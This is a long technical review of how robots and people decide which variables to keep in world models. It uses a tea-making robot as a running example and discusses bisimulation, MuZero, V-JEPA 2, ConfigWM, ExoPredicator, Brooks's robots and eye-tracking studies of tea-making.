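A noise variable can be left out if it does not affect s, the rest of the state, and actions do not affect the noise. The noise must also not affect the reward, a condition that *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) states explicitly. It may still follow a pattern of its own. Under these conditions, merging states that differ only in the noise changes neither the rewards nor the dynamics of s. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) uses a similar argument to show that the coarsest bisimulation always ignores such noise.

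Ignoring noise can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. Efroni and colleagues give an algorithm that needs an amount of data growing roughly with (SA)²H, where S is the number of states without the noise, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. Twenty more variables like the radio would raise the number of full states from 16 to about 17 million, while S would stay at 16. The guarantee holds only if actions have nearly predictable results and each observation contains enough information to identify the state. A closed steel kettle fails the second requirement because its contents aren't visible.

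Some irrelevant variables are not exogenous. The robot can leave a cupboard door open, so the door is not exogenous, but bisimulation can still drop it if it affects nothing else in the task. The radio, however, stops being noise if it is loud enough to drown out the robot's warning that the cup is hot.

### A toddler on one day in a thousand

In an invented example, a toddler comes into the kitchen on one day in a thousand. If the robot pours boiling water while the toddler is there, the chance of a scald is 10 per cent, but waiting is safe. The robot can't control when the toddler comes, but whether the toddler is there affects what it should do.

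| | Matters to the task | Doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Robot can change it | Water in the kettle | Cupboard door left open |
| Robot can't change it | Toddler in the kitchen | Radio |

The toddler is not exogenous noise, because a scald affects the reward, or should. Bisimulation also keeps the toddler, because it compares a kitchen with the toddler directly to one without, regardless of how often each occurs. Allowing nearly equal states to merge doesn't change this, because a 10 per cent chance of a scald is a large difference between the two kitchens. Even the rule based on best actions keeps the toddler once the kettle has boiled and the bag is in the cup, because the robot should wait instead of pouring if the toddler is there. The rule can ignore the toddler while the kettle is empty, because the best action is to fill it either way.

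Rarity matters only when someone averages over many days. If the robot makes one cup of tea a day and ignores the toddler, it will scald the child about once in 10,000 cups. Suppose a scald is as bad as losing L cups of tea, and the daily check for a toddler takes time worth a hundredth of a cup. Leaving the toddler out then loses an average of L/10,000 cups a day, so the check is worthwhile only if L is above 100. Any sensible household would set L far higher. But if the goal is only to make cups of tea, L is 0, and a designer following this calculation would leave the toddler out of the model.

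The recordings a model learns from may contain no toddlers and no examples of a rare kettle fault. More recordings would help, but the training method can also discard variables that do appear in the data.

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested this with small synthetic images. A patch in one corner was randomly on or off, and the reward depended on choosing the action that matched it. Pendharkar trained networks to predict their own future latent states, the approach behind V-JEPA 2. A simple classifier reading their latent states correctly identified whether the patch was on 51 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Making the latent state 64 times larger barely helped. When the networks also learned to predict the reward, the classifier was right every time. With reward labels on only 2 per cent of the transitions,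 it was right 77 per cent of the time.

These results show that a predictor can discard something the task depends on, but the toddler might be easier to represent than the patch. The patch was on half the time and changed unpredictably from one step to the next, whereas a toddler who is in the room now will probably be there a second later. Reward labels would be harder to get, because engineers who labelled 2 per cent of days at random would label a day with a toddler about once in 50,000 days.

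*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) models uncontrollable variables separately, instead of discarding them, when they influence the reward. For example, if a household robot's actions don't affect when a toddler comes into the room, recordings from the home can show how often this happens, even on days when the robot did nothing. This doesn't work if the toddler comes in to look at the robot, because the robot's actions can then affect when the toddler arrives.

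### How people simplify a maze

People also have to decide what to leave out when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, published in *Nature* the following year, propose that they weigh the usefulness of a representation against its complexity. A construal c is a chosen set of cause-and-effect relationships, such as "walking into the couch stops me". The person makes a plan π_c as if those were the only ones, and then has to carry it out in the real world. The value of representing the problem that way is

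VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) measures how well the plan works in reality and |c| is the number of relationships considered. In their example, someone plans to pull a coffee table across the living room without considering the couch behind them. The plan works perfectly in the imagined room, but in the real one the person backs into the couch and stumbles.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea with mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the middle and seven other obstacles, and participants moved a dot around them to a goal. The formula subtracted one point for each step and each obstacle considered, so considering an obstacle was worthwhile only if doing so saved more than one step. In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The formula predicted which obstacles would get high ratings, but an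 obstacle's distance from the person's path was a better predictor, so people might simply have remembered what they passed.

Ho and colleagues therefore designed four mazes with obstacles that affected the best route but were far away from it. After finishing, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose which they thought was right. The formula predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, even after the researchers accounted for the answers of 88 people who had only looked at the same patterns and 80 who had followed a marked trail through the mazes without planning. In two further experiments, with 346 people in total, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants pointed at them with the mouse. The formula predicted which obstacles they looked at and for how long.

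On all nine measures in these experiments, the formula was one of the two most important predictors when combined with ten alternatives. This is good evidence that people attend to what affects their plan, not only to what is nearby, but it doesn't show that they calculate anything like the formula. The mazes also had no rare events, and participants could see every obstacle, or reveal it with the mouse, before they moved. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) later reversed this approach to infer from people's behaviour what they had attended to.

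People also represent things that don't help. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the original experiments and ran a new one with eye tracking. When people were aware of an obstacle, they tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, including ones that had no effect on the route. Their awareness matched the formula better when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze. The researchers explain this by comparing attention to a spotlight, which covers an area instead of picking out single objects. By analogy, someone planning how to lift a kettle may also notice the spoon beside it, even if it doesn't matter.

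### Judging relevance without a complete model

To work out the formula's predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer make a plan for every possible subset of the seven obstacles (128 subsets) and test each plan in the full maze. Planning once with all seven obstacles would have taken less computation. They present the procedure as a standard against which to compare people, and leave open how people find a good construal.

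The same difficulty affects most of the definitions above. Grouping the tea states required the transition function for all 64, including the radio. Rules based on best values require finding those values first, which means solving the task that the abstraction was supposed to simplify. Jong and Stone write, in slides on finding irrelevant variables automatically, that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies". Learning from rewards doesn't avoid the problem either. Efroni and colleagues point out that until an agent receives its first reward, every state looks equally unrewarding, so bisimulation merges them all. A robot that has never made tea would therefore treat both the kettle and the radio as irrelevant.

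One objection to partial models is that they save nothing, because an agent would need the complete model to decide what to leave out. The objection is sound when the goal is to find the exact best abstraction for a single new task. The replies all involve giving up some part of that goal, usually exactness.

Working out which variables matter can take a lot of computation, but an agent can do it once and reuse the result. Jong and Stone propose finding abstractions in easy problems and transferring them to hard ones. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of related problems, noting which variables matter in each, and keeping every variable that mattered in at least one. A robot that has made tea in fifty small kitchens could learn this way that the radio never matters and that the cup's colour sometimes does. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions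 with guarantees that cover a distribution of tasks. These methods suit a robot that will make tea thousands of times, but Walsh and colleagues warn that the chosen variables may be insufficient when the sample is small or the new problem is unusual. If the toddler visits on one day in a thousand, there is a 95 per cent chance that fifty days of practice will include no visit.

The robot can also test which variables matter by acting in the kitchen itself, without a model of it. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) has an agent try out actions before it learns a policy, find which inputs respond, and mask the rest. This requires no knowledge of the best plan. It would correctly remove the radio, but it would also remove the toddler, who doesn't respond to the robot's actions either. The method assumes that the inputs it masks have no effect on the task. Testing that assumption would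 require the robot to pour with the toddler present, which is too dangerous to try.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) states the paradox directly and argues that people avoid it by building a representation as they plan, rather than choosing one in advance. In this account, a person starts with very little, such as the dot and the goal. They imagine one step, look at the part of the scene where it leads, and add any object that would get in the way before imagining the next step. They may forget objects that haven't mattered for a while. Using this method, the tea robot would plan a straight reach for the kettle, look along that path, notice the vase, and only then add the vase to its model.

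Chen and colleagues compared this account with the formula from Ho and colleagues, using the original maze data. In the two experiments with hidden obstacles, their model's predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with how often people looked at each obstacle, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the formula. In a memory experiment, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.95 for their model and 0.93 for the formula. In 40 randomly generated mazes, the step-by-step method represented fewer objects on average and gave the best balance of route length, memory and computation under most weightings of the three. Including every object was better when computation was weighted heavily and memory lightly.

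This is the strongest reply, because it describes a procedure that works on a new task without ever building the full model. However, the method identifies only what matters to the current plan, so it can miss a better route elsewhere. It also worked in scenes where objects affect each other only at close range and everything stays in view. A kitchen may not meet these conditions. A tripped circuit breaker may be in the hall, and the toddler may not yet have reached the path from the kettle to the cup when the robot checks it.

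## Methods that model only the relevant variables

Engineers usually select the relevant variables by choosing what a network has to predict in training, and seldom apply the formal tests for relevance directly. The network tends to discard information that doesn't help with that prediction. A network that only has to predict whether a robot will succeed in making tea can discard the details of the wall tiles, which it would have to keep if it had to reconstruct every camera image.

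Methods that model only the relevant variables are often compared with Dreamer, a line of agents that learn by reconstructing images. DreamerV3 (2023) compresses each camera image into a latent state, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from it. The agent then practises on predicted sequences of latent states. The decoder's error is measured over every pixel, so in an image of a kettle against tiles, the tiles take up part of the latent state too. Islam and Huber (2026) argue in *TaskSense* that standard tests make this problem hard to see because their backgrounds are still and the relevant object fills much of the image.

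Four families of methods avoid redrawing the whole image. They predict rewards and values, predict latent states, select part of the image first, or replace the image with a list of facts.

### Predicting reward, value and policy

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, never has to predict an image or a board position. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

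- The representation function turns past observations into a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (the expected total of future rewards).

In training, MuZero starts from a recorded situation, runs the model forward five steps using the actions it actually took, and adds up the errors:

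loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error), for k = 0 to 5

The training target for the reward is the recorded reward, and the target for the policy is the mix of moves that the tree search preferred. The target for the value is the final result in board games. In Atari video games, it is the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The training loss also includes a small term that discourages large weights.

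Suppose the tea robot earns a reward of 1 for making tea, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. With a full kettle it needs three actions (switch on, add the bag, pour), so the value is 0.9² = 0.81. With an empty kettle it needs four, so the value is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The hidden state therefore has to distinguish a full kettle from an empty one. The radio affects none of the three predictions, so training doesn't require the hidden state to record it or to leave it out.

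In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, which was given the exact rules, and it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041, on a scale where human testers score 100, compared with 1,921 for the best earlier program. It needed 20 billion frames of play. A version that reused old recordings more scored 731 with 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. A robot learning kitchen tasks this way would fail during much of that practice, for example by spilling things.

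Planning with a learned model helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero performed as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect model, even when both searched for ten seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, longer searches brought small gains that levelled off at about 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even when it took each move straight from its policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that planning may have helped less in Atari because the model was less accurate.

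*What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) found that the learned model is also less reliable when evaluating policies that weren't used in training, which limits how much further planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours actions that already have a high probability under the policy, and the model is more accurate for those actions. This fits the principle of value equivalence, under which a model has to give correct scores only for a chosen set of policies and scoring functions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a narrower version of the principle, proposed by Grimm and colleagues in 2021, comes closest to MuZero's training objective.

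The original dynamics function returns a single next state for each action, so a plan can't include different actions for different chance outcomes. Suppose a kettle's switch works 60 per cent of the time. Pouring earns 1 if the water is hot and nothing if it is cold, and asking a person for help earns 0.5 in either case. A robot that checks the water before deciding earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average. A planner that predicts only one outcome has to choose between pouring every time, which earns 0.6 on average, and asking every time, which earns 0.5. A 2022 extension, also described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, adds a step between the action and the next state, so that the same action can lead to different states by chance.

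Other successors adapted MuZero to new settings. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) uses a version that handles continuous robot movements by planning over a sample of possible actions. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites versions for learning from limited data and for video compression.

### Predicting latent states instead of pixels

MuZero's training signal depends on rewards, and internet video contains none. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, can learn from video alone by predicting latent states. In V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues used on robot arms, one encoder receives a video with patches missing, and a predictor estimates the latent states of the missing patches. A second encoder receives the full video and computes the target states. The loss is the average absolute difference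 between the estimates and the targets.

If the encoder turned every video into the same numbers, the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues make the second encoder a slowly moving average of the first and never adjust it directly to reduce the error.

The encoders can leave out unpredictable detail even when it is relevant to the task. The networks in Pendharkar's experiment discarded an unpredictable patch that determined the reward. The encoders may also keep irrelevant detail that is easy to predict, such as the tiles.

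The latent state can contain more numbers than the image, even though the network doesn't have to predict every detail. In the robot version, a camera image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values, and its latent state contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers.

The choice of video also affects what the encoder learns. Assran and colleagues used 22 million videos and images. They filtered the largest source, a collection of YouTube videos, by keeping only scenes that resembled those in several smaller collections, one of them filmed in kitchens. In a comparison of two encoders trained only on the YouTube videos, filtering raised average accuracy on recognition tests by 1.4 percentage points.

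For the robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on about 23,000 recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts. The predictor receives the latent state of an image, the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and a movement. It predicts the latent state a quarter of a second later. It also trains on two-step predictions, which reduces the build-up of errors.

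To plan, the robot encodes its current image and an image of the goal. It tries random movements in the model, keeps those whose predicted latent states are closest to that of the goal image, draws new movements similar to them, and repeats. It then carries out the first movement, at most about 13 centimetres, and plans again from a new image.

Using one uncalibrated camera, this method brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target in three reaching tests. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the robot needed three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished placement. It switched to the second image after four steps and to the third after another ten. Assran and colleagues ran ten trials of each grasping and placing task, enough to show that the method can work in a new laboratory but too few to measure its reliability precisely.

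V-JEPA 2-AC receives no force readings, so lifting a kettle would give it no information about the water inside unless the weight visibly changed how the arm moved. Latent prediction can also fail when irrelevant objects move. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWM, a smaller latent predictor, on pushing a T-shaped block into position in a simulation. LeWM succeeded in 81.3 per cent of trials. When an extra T-shaped block moved in the images, it succeeded in 4.0 per cent, the same as random actions, even though it had trained on images with the extra block.

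### Selecting before predicting

TaskSense puts a filter in front of DreamerV3. It divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid and uses the previous latent state to decide how much attention each square should get. It then dims the squares with low attention, and the decoder has to rebuild only the dimmed image. The training loss has four parts:

loss = Dreamer's latent prediction loss + error in rebuilding the dimmed image + 0.1 × average attention + error in guessing the last action

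The penalty on attention favours removing as much of the image as possible, and by itself could lead the filter to remove everything. The last term prevents this by requiring the network to predict the agent's last action from the change between two filtered images, so the filter has to leave the moving parts visible. In a task with a running cheetah, attention concentrated on the legs and mostly excluded the torso and the background.

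Islam and Huber compared TaskSense with DreamerV3 on six simulated tasks, each scored out of 1,000. In the distracting version, a randomly chosen frame of natural video replaced the background at every step. TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 averaged 397. Nearly all of the difference came from three running and walking tasks. The two methods did almost equally well on a fourth task, and both scored badly on the other two.

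With plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. Islam and Huber describe this as matching DreamerV3, but on the Walker Run task TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724. They also acknowledge that the features that reveal an agent's action may not be the ones that matter to its reward. For example, a kettle's indicator light goes out without the robot moving, so it doesn't help the network predict the robot's action.

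Filtering the input is risky for a robot that handles objects. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, point out that a filter showing only the robot would remove the cup its gripper is approaching. Their network receives the whole image, but its training loss counts errors only on the robot's pixels. The training videos have no record of the robot's actions, so the network infers a code for what the robot did between frames. A few labelled examples then link the codes to real movements.

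With distracting backgrounds and exact outlines of the robot, this method raised average performance on four movement tasks from 8 to 38 per cent of an expert's. On ten robot-arm tasks, it raised the success rate from 64 to 84 per cent of the expert's. But an earlier method that divides the image into objects and masks the input reached 83 per cent on the arm tasks, so this comparison does little to support the argument about the cup.

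ConfigWM, proposed by Shen and colleagues, uses a written query, such as "red T block", to select which objects to model. Its encoder learns to take a cluttered image and a query and predict the latent state of a clean version of the image, without the other lookalike objects. The team built 57 million of these training examples, then froze the encoder and trained a second model to predict how the selected state changes under each action.

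ConfigWM was tested with up to eight distractors, which were moving lookalikes pasted into the images. The table shows the percentage of successful trials for each model when it was trained and tested with the same number of distractors. The "no query" model uses a frozen general-purpose image encoder and is otherwise built like ConfigWM.

| Task | Distractors | Random actions | LeWM | No query | ConfigWM |
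|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move between two rooms | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| | 1 | 30.0 | 64.0 | 93.3 | 97.3 |
| | 8 | 30.0 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 94.0 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 0 | 4.0 | 81.3 | 58.7 | 49.3 |
| | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 46.7 |
| | 8 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| Move a cube with an arm | 0 | 53.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| | 1 | 53.3 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 74.0 |
| | 8 | 53.3 | 52.7 | 53.3 | 68.0 |

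With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept an average of 83.8 per cent of its success rate on clean images, while the other models kept 42.0 per cent. The cube task inflates ConfigWM's average, because random actions already succeed more than half the time there. With the distractors, ConfigWM's lead over random actions in that task fell from 30 percentage points to 15.

The query affects what the robot does. With distractors present, naming the wrong object in the query cut average success from 67.8 to 31.6 per cent, close to the 29.1 per cent for random actions. But the comparison with other models doesn't isolate the effect of the query, because only ConfigWM's encoder learned from clean versions of cluttered images. The distractors also existed only in the images, so they could never block the real object, and ignoring them was always right.

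For real video, Shen and colleagues have a vision-language model suggest plausible but irrelevant objects, which an editing program adds to the images. The encoder then learns to ignore them. This worked in tests of what the encoder represents, but those tests did not involve planning. The method also relies on the vision-language model to judge relevance, so if the model suggested adding a toddler to a picture of someone making tea, the encoder would learn to ignore toddlers.

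### Replacing the image with facts

*EXOPREDICATOR* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces its method with the example of a kettle. Once a robot has switched the kettle on, the water heats up by itself, and the robot can chop vegetables in the meantime. To plan this, the robot needs a model in which switching on the kettle leads to boiling water after a delay, but the model doesn't need to include the temperature at every moment.

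ExoPredicator describes a kitchen with predicates, which are yes/no tests such as "the kettle is full" or "the tap is on". Each predicate is a short Python program. The abstract state is the list of tests that are currently true, so anything without a predicate, such as the tiles or the exact temperature, is left out of the model.

Facts change through two kinds of process. The robot's own actions, such as pressing a switch, are "endogenous", and processes that run by themselves, such as heating, are "exogenous". Efroni and colleagues used "exogenous" for noise irrelevant to the task, whereas here heating matters to the task and the robot can start it. Each process has conditions for starting, conditions that must continue to hold, an effect, a strength and a range of likely delays.

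In the experiment closest to making tea, a simulated robot fills a jug at a tap and heats it on a burner. These are three of the rules it learned:

| Process | Conditions | Effect | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | Tap on, jug under tap | Jug is full | 33 steps |
| Heating | Burner on, full jug on burner | Jug is hot | 18 steps |
| Spilling | Tap on, no jug under tap | Water spills | 1 step |

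The planner jumps from one change in the facts to the next. If the robot puts the jug under the running tap and waits, the planner skips about 33 steps to when the jug is full. Once the jug is on the lit burner, it skips about 18 more to when the jug is hot. These two jumps replace about 51 separate predictions. The robot can also act during a delay, for example by lighting the burner while the jug fills.

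The training signal is how well a set of rules explains the recorded changes of fact, with a preference for simple rules. ExoPredicator starts with one or two demonstrations, then tries tasks and revises its rules. A language model suggests predicates and likely conditions, and a statistical score selects among the conditions. The system keeps predicates that help the planner find, with little search, plans similar to the successful demonstrations. Without the language model's suggestions, a single process could have as many as 2⁵⁰ possible sets of conditions.

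Liang and colleagues tested ExoPredicator in five simulated environments, with 50 new tasks in each. The robot had to serve coffee, water plants, boil water, topple dominoes, or steer a ball with fans. It solved nearly all the coffee, domino and fan tasks, and over 80 per cent of the plant-watering and water-boiling tasks. A reinforcement learning system did worse even with a thousand times as many interactions. A version of ExoPredicator with hand-written rules but the same delay for every process solved almost nothing, so the delays were essential.

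Some of the failures at boiling water came from a missing rule. The robot learned that water spills when there is no jug under a running tap, but not that it also spills when the jug is full. ExoPredicator allows only one self-running process for each effect, so it can't store the two causes of a spill as separate rules. A single predicate covering both cases would solve the problem, but the researchers' instructions to the language model ruled out predicates that combine conditions with "or".

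The tests also left out much of the difficulty of perception. The robot started with skills such as picking up and placing objects, and the simulator supplied every object feature that a relevant predicate might need. A real robot would have to work out these features itself, such as whether a closed steel kettle is full.

### When the next task needs a missing variable

Suppose a robot has learned to make tea in any cup, using a model that leaves out the cup's colour. If someone later asks for tea in the blue cup, more search won't help, because a plan scores the same whichever cup it uses. How hard this is to fix depends largely on whether the colour is still available elsewhere in the system.

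A model like MuZero needs the most retraining. Its reward, value and policy predictions are all specific to the old goal, and its hidden state may contain no information about colour. The stored camera images still show colour, so if the robot has sometimes used the blue cup, engineers can mark those recordings as successes and retrain the model on them. Otherwise, the robot needs new practice.

With V-JEPA 2-AC, the person can supply a new goal image that shows tea in the blue cup. Engineers don't need to retrain the model if the encoder has kept the colour, which it probably has, because the colour of one part of a cup helps predict the rest. But if the encoder has lost a variable, the robot's predictor can't recover it from the latent state, so engineers would have to retrain the encoder or add another input.

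TaskSense would have to learn a new pattern of attention if its filter had dimmed the part of the image that shows the colour. ConfigWM is designed for this kind of change. A new query, "blue cup", would select a different object from the same image without retraining, if the encoder had learned to handle such queries. In the tests, the queries named objects by colours the encoder had seen in training. A query also has to include everything that matters, so "blue cup" would not be enough to make the encoder keep the toddler.

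ExoPredicator needs only a new predicate for the colour and a rule that uses it, and its rules about filling and heating remain valid. It did something similar in the plant task, where plants grow only if the robot waters them from a jug that matches the pot: it invented a predicate for matching colours and used it to plan. In the experiments, however, it listed candidate predicates only once, based on the first demonstrations. If a variable started to matter later, the system could need a new list of candidates and a sensor that can detect the variable.

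All of these repairs require someone to notice that a variable is missing. The person will probably complain if the robot uses the wrong cup, but if its model leaves out the toddler, people may not notice until the child is scalded.

### The case for reconstruction

Researchers who train a world model to reconstruct as much of the image as possible can avoid many of these repairs, and can then reuse the model for tasks they hadn't planned for.

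*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a recent example, Dreamer 4. One network learns to compress video frames by reconstructing frames that have been partly hidden. Another learns to predict the compressed frames that follow each action. After training these networks, the engineers add a policy and a reward model, and the policy improves by training in imagined rollouts.

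*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with later additions, describes a world model trained on 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, with their keyboard and mouse actions but no rewards. The model was accurate enough for policies to train entirely on experience it simulated. A new goal in the same game would therefore need a new reward model and policy, but not necessarily a new world model.

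Reconstruction also provides much more training information than reward does. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels gives the model 12,288 values to predict, even if the robot has never made tea. Islam and Huber agree that reward alone is a weak signal, which is why TaskSense still reconstructs part of the image. MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC both plan without a decoder, so Islam and Huber go too far when they say that methods without one give up the model needed for planning in imagination. A decoder does let engineers see what the model predicts.

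Training a model to reconstruct images doesn't guarantee that it keeps every detail, because something as small as an indicator light contributes little to the total error. Distracting backgrounds cut DreamerV3's average score from 777 to 397, which suggests that reconstructing them interfered with the task. Dreamer 4 is more powerful, but it takes longer to produce each rollout.

A compromise is to keep a general-purpose encoder and select from its output for each task. ConfigWM comes close to this, but it can perform worse than a model with a task-specific encoder when there is nothing to filter out. On the block-pushing task without distractors, LeWM, which learned its encoder for that task, succeeded in 81.3 per cent of trials. The frozen general-purpose encoder reached 58.7 per cent and ConfigWM 49.3 per cent, so most of the gap between LeWM and ConfigWM was present before the query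 was added.

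## Acting on a model that reaches only a few steps ahead

A model with the right variables may still be useful only for the next few movements, because its errors build up over long rollouts. A robot can compensate by looking at its surroundings often and predicting as little as possible. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Brooks (1990) defended an extreme version of this idea. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. In his view, a robot that senses the world in the right way and often enough has little use for a description of it.

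### Robots without a central model

Brooks led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers at the time usually gave a robot a symbolic description of its surroundings to reason about. Brooks objected that the right description depends on the task, since reaching some bananas takes different information from deciding whether they are rotten.

His group built its robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors. The first layer of a robot called Allen treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with nearer obstacles pushing harder. The second layer made the robot wander in a new random direction about every ten seconds, and the third steered it toward distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but obstacle avoidance kept running while the higher layers were active.

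Another robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules never sent each other messages. A laser-based can finder turned the robot until its arm was in front of a can, and the arm began to move once its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Herbert did not predict what would happen next. Brooks considered this an advantage, because the robot could make use of a lucky accident or react at once to something moving towards it. A tea robot built this way could still fetch a kettle if someone moved it partway through the task.

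Brooks rejected only some kinds of internal model. A later robot, Toto, recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors and linked neighbouring ones into a map, which it used to travel to a chosen place. The map was spread over many small modules, but it held information about places that Toto could not sense at the time. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares its title with one of Brooks's papers, quotes his later reply to critics, in which he wrote that he had rejected the traditional kinds of representation but that a robot could still contain partial models of the world.

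### What looking cannot reveal

A robot can't see how an action would change the kitchen until it has taken that action. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, offer a way to tell when this matters. They define a task's horizon as the number of future actions a robot has to consider to choose the current one. A task can take many actions and still have a short horizon if each next action is obvious from the current state, as is roughly the case with collecting cans. Tasks that involve handling several objects tend to have longer horizons, because early actions restrict later ones. For example, a robot putting away a box of sugar shouldn't leave anything in front of the pantry door before opening it.

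Suppose the tea robot is about to put a full kettle down in front of the cupboard that holds the cups. Its camera image shows a clear space and a closed door, but it doesn't show that the door will hit the kettle when opened. The robot can discover this mistake afterwards and move the kettle in a few seconds. But if it pours boiling water over someone's hand, it can't undo the harm, however quickly its sensors detect it.

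A defender of Brooks could reply that the designer can add a layer that keeps the space in front of doors clear. This works for every problem the designer thought of. The added layer also puts information about consequences into the robot's behaviour, which fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues that a general agent's choices reveal a model of its environment. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez argue that a fixed policy must contain the solutions to all the problems the robot could ever face before it leaves the factory. A planner can work out a solution when the problem comes up, although they concede that this makes it slower to act. They favour planning systems in their own work. Their argument is also about design, so it doesn't show how well such a robot would do in a kitchen.

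### Where people look when they make tea

People making tea rely heavily on looking. Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999), in *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, recorded three people as each made a cup of tea in a small university kitchen. They had seen the kitchen once, on an earlier day, but the researchers had since moved the kettle, the teapot and other objects, so each person had to search for them. A head-mounted camera recorded the scene and the direction of gaze to within about one degree, and a second camera filmed from across the room. The researchers examined about 36,000 frames, covering roughly four minutes per person.

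The recordings contained 137 actions, each centred on one object, such as picking up the kettle. The eyes typically reached the object 0.56 seconds before the first sign of the hand's movement towards it. The eyes moved on to the next object about 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished with the current one. Actions without any waiting lasted 3.3 seconds on average and involved about seven fixations, the brief pauses of the eye between jumps.

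Fewer than 5 per cent of fixations landed on something irrelevant. While taking the kettle to the sink and filling it, one person looked mainly at the kettle, then at the sink, the lid, the taps and the stream of water, with a single stray glance at the sink tidy. Land and colleagues could link about a third of fixations on objects to one of four purposes:

- finding an object for later use
- directing the hand, or something in it, to a new place
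- guiding two objects together, such as the kettle and its lid
- checking a variable, such as the water level.

These results partly support Brooks. The three people mostly looked at each object as they needed it, rather than studying the whole kitchen first and then working from memory. They did this even though making tea was so familiar that some psychologists would have expected them to do it without checking. But they also located some objects long before using them, and to look at the tap before reaching for it, a person has to know that the tap comes next. That knowledge might be a memorised list of steps or a prediction of what each step would do. Eye movements don't show which it was, or what a person noticed at the edge of vision or remembered from the day before.

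Other studies suggest that looking ahead is part of doing the task well. Forde, Rusted and colleagues, in *The eyes have it*, studied a patient, FK, whose everyday actions had become badly disorganised. Unlike healthy volunteers, FK never glanced ahead at objects he was about to use when making tea, and he looked at irrelevant objects more often. With only one patient, it's unclear whether the missing glances caused the disorganisation or resulted from it. In healthy people, *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks* reports that the eyes reached an object 0.18 seconds before the hand under a light mental load, and 0.08 seconds before under a heavy one. That study had ten people in each group, and its figures aren't directly comparable with those of Land and colleagues, who measured the lead differently.

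### How far ahead a learned model can guide a robot

Using a learned model to guide a robot's actions also requires knowing how far ahead the model's predictions are reliable. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured this distance in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*. They took five existing visual encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, and trained a model on top of each to predict how movements change the latent state. Most of the tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing the button on a coffee machine.

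The measurement depends on two distances, both counted in control steps, each of which consists of two small arm movements. The rollout length, K, is the number of steps the model predicts. The target distance, L, is how many steps ahead the target lies on an expert's path through the task. With K = 5 and L = 20, the planner predicts five steps and compares the results with an image from twenty steps ahead on the expert's path.

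At various points in the expert's run, Alrasheed and colleagues compared the expert's next moves with 100 random sequences of the same length. The planner scored each sequence by how close it came to the target:

score = the smallest value of 1 − cos(ẑ(t + k), z(t + L)), for k = 1 to K

Here ẑ is the latent state that the model predicts after k steps, and z is the latent state of the target image. 1 − cos is zero when ẑ and z point in the same direction, so a lower score is better. The researchers counted the ranking as reliable if, on average, no more than 10 of the 100 random sequences beat the expert's.

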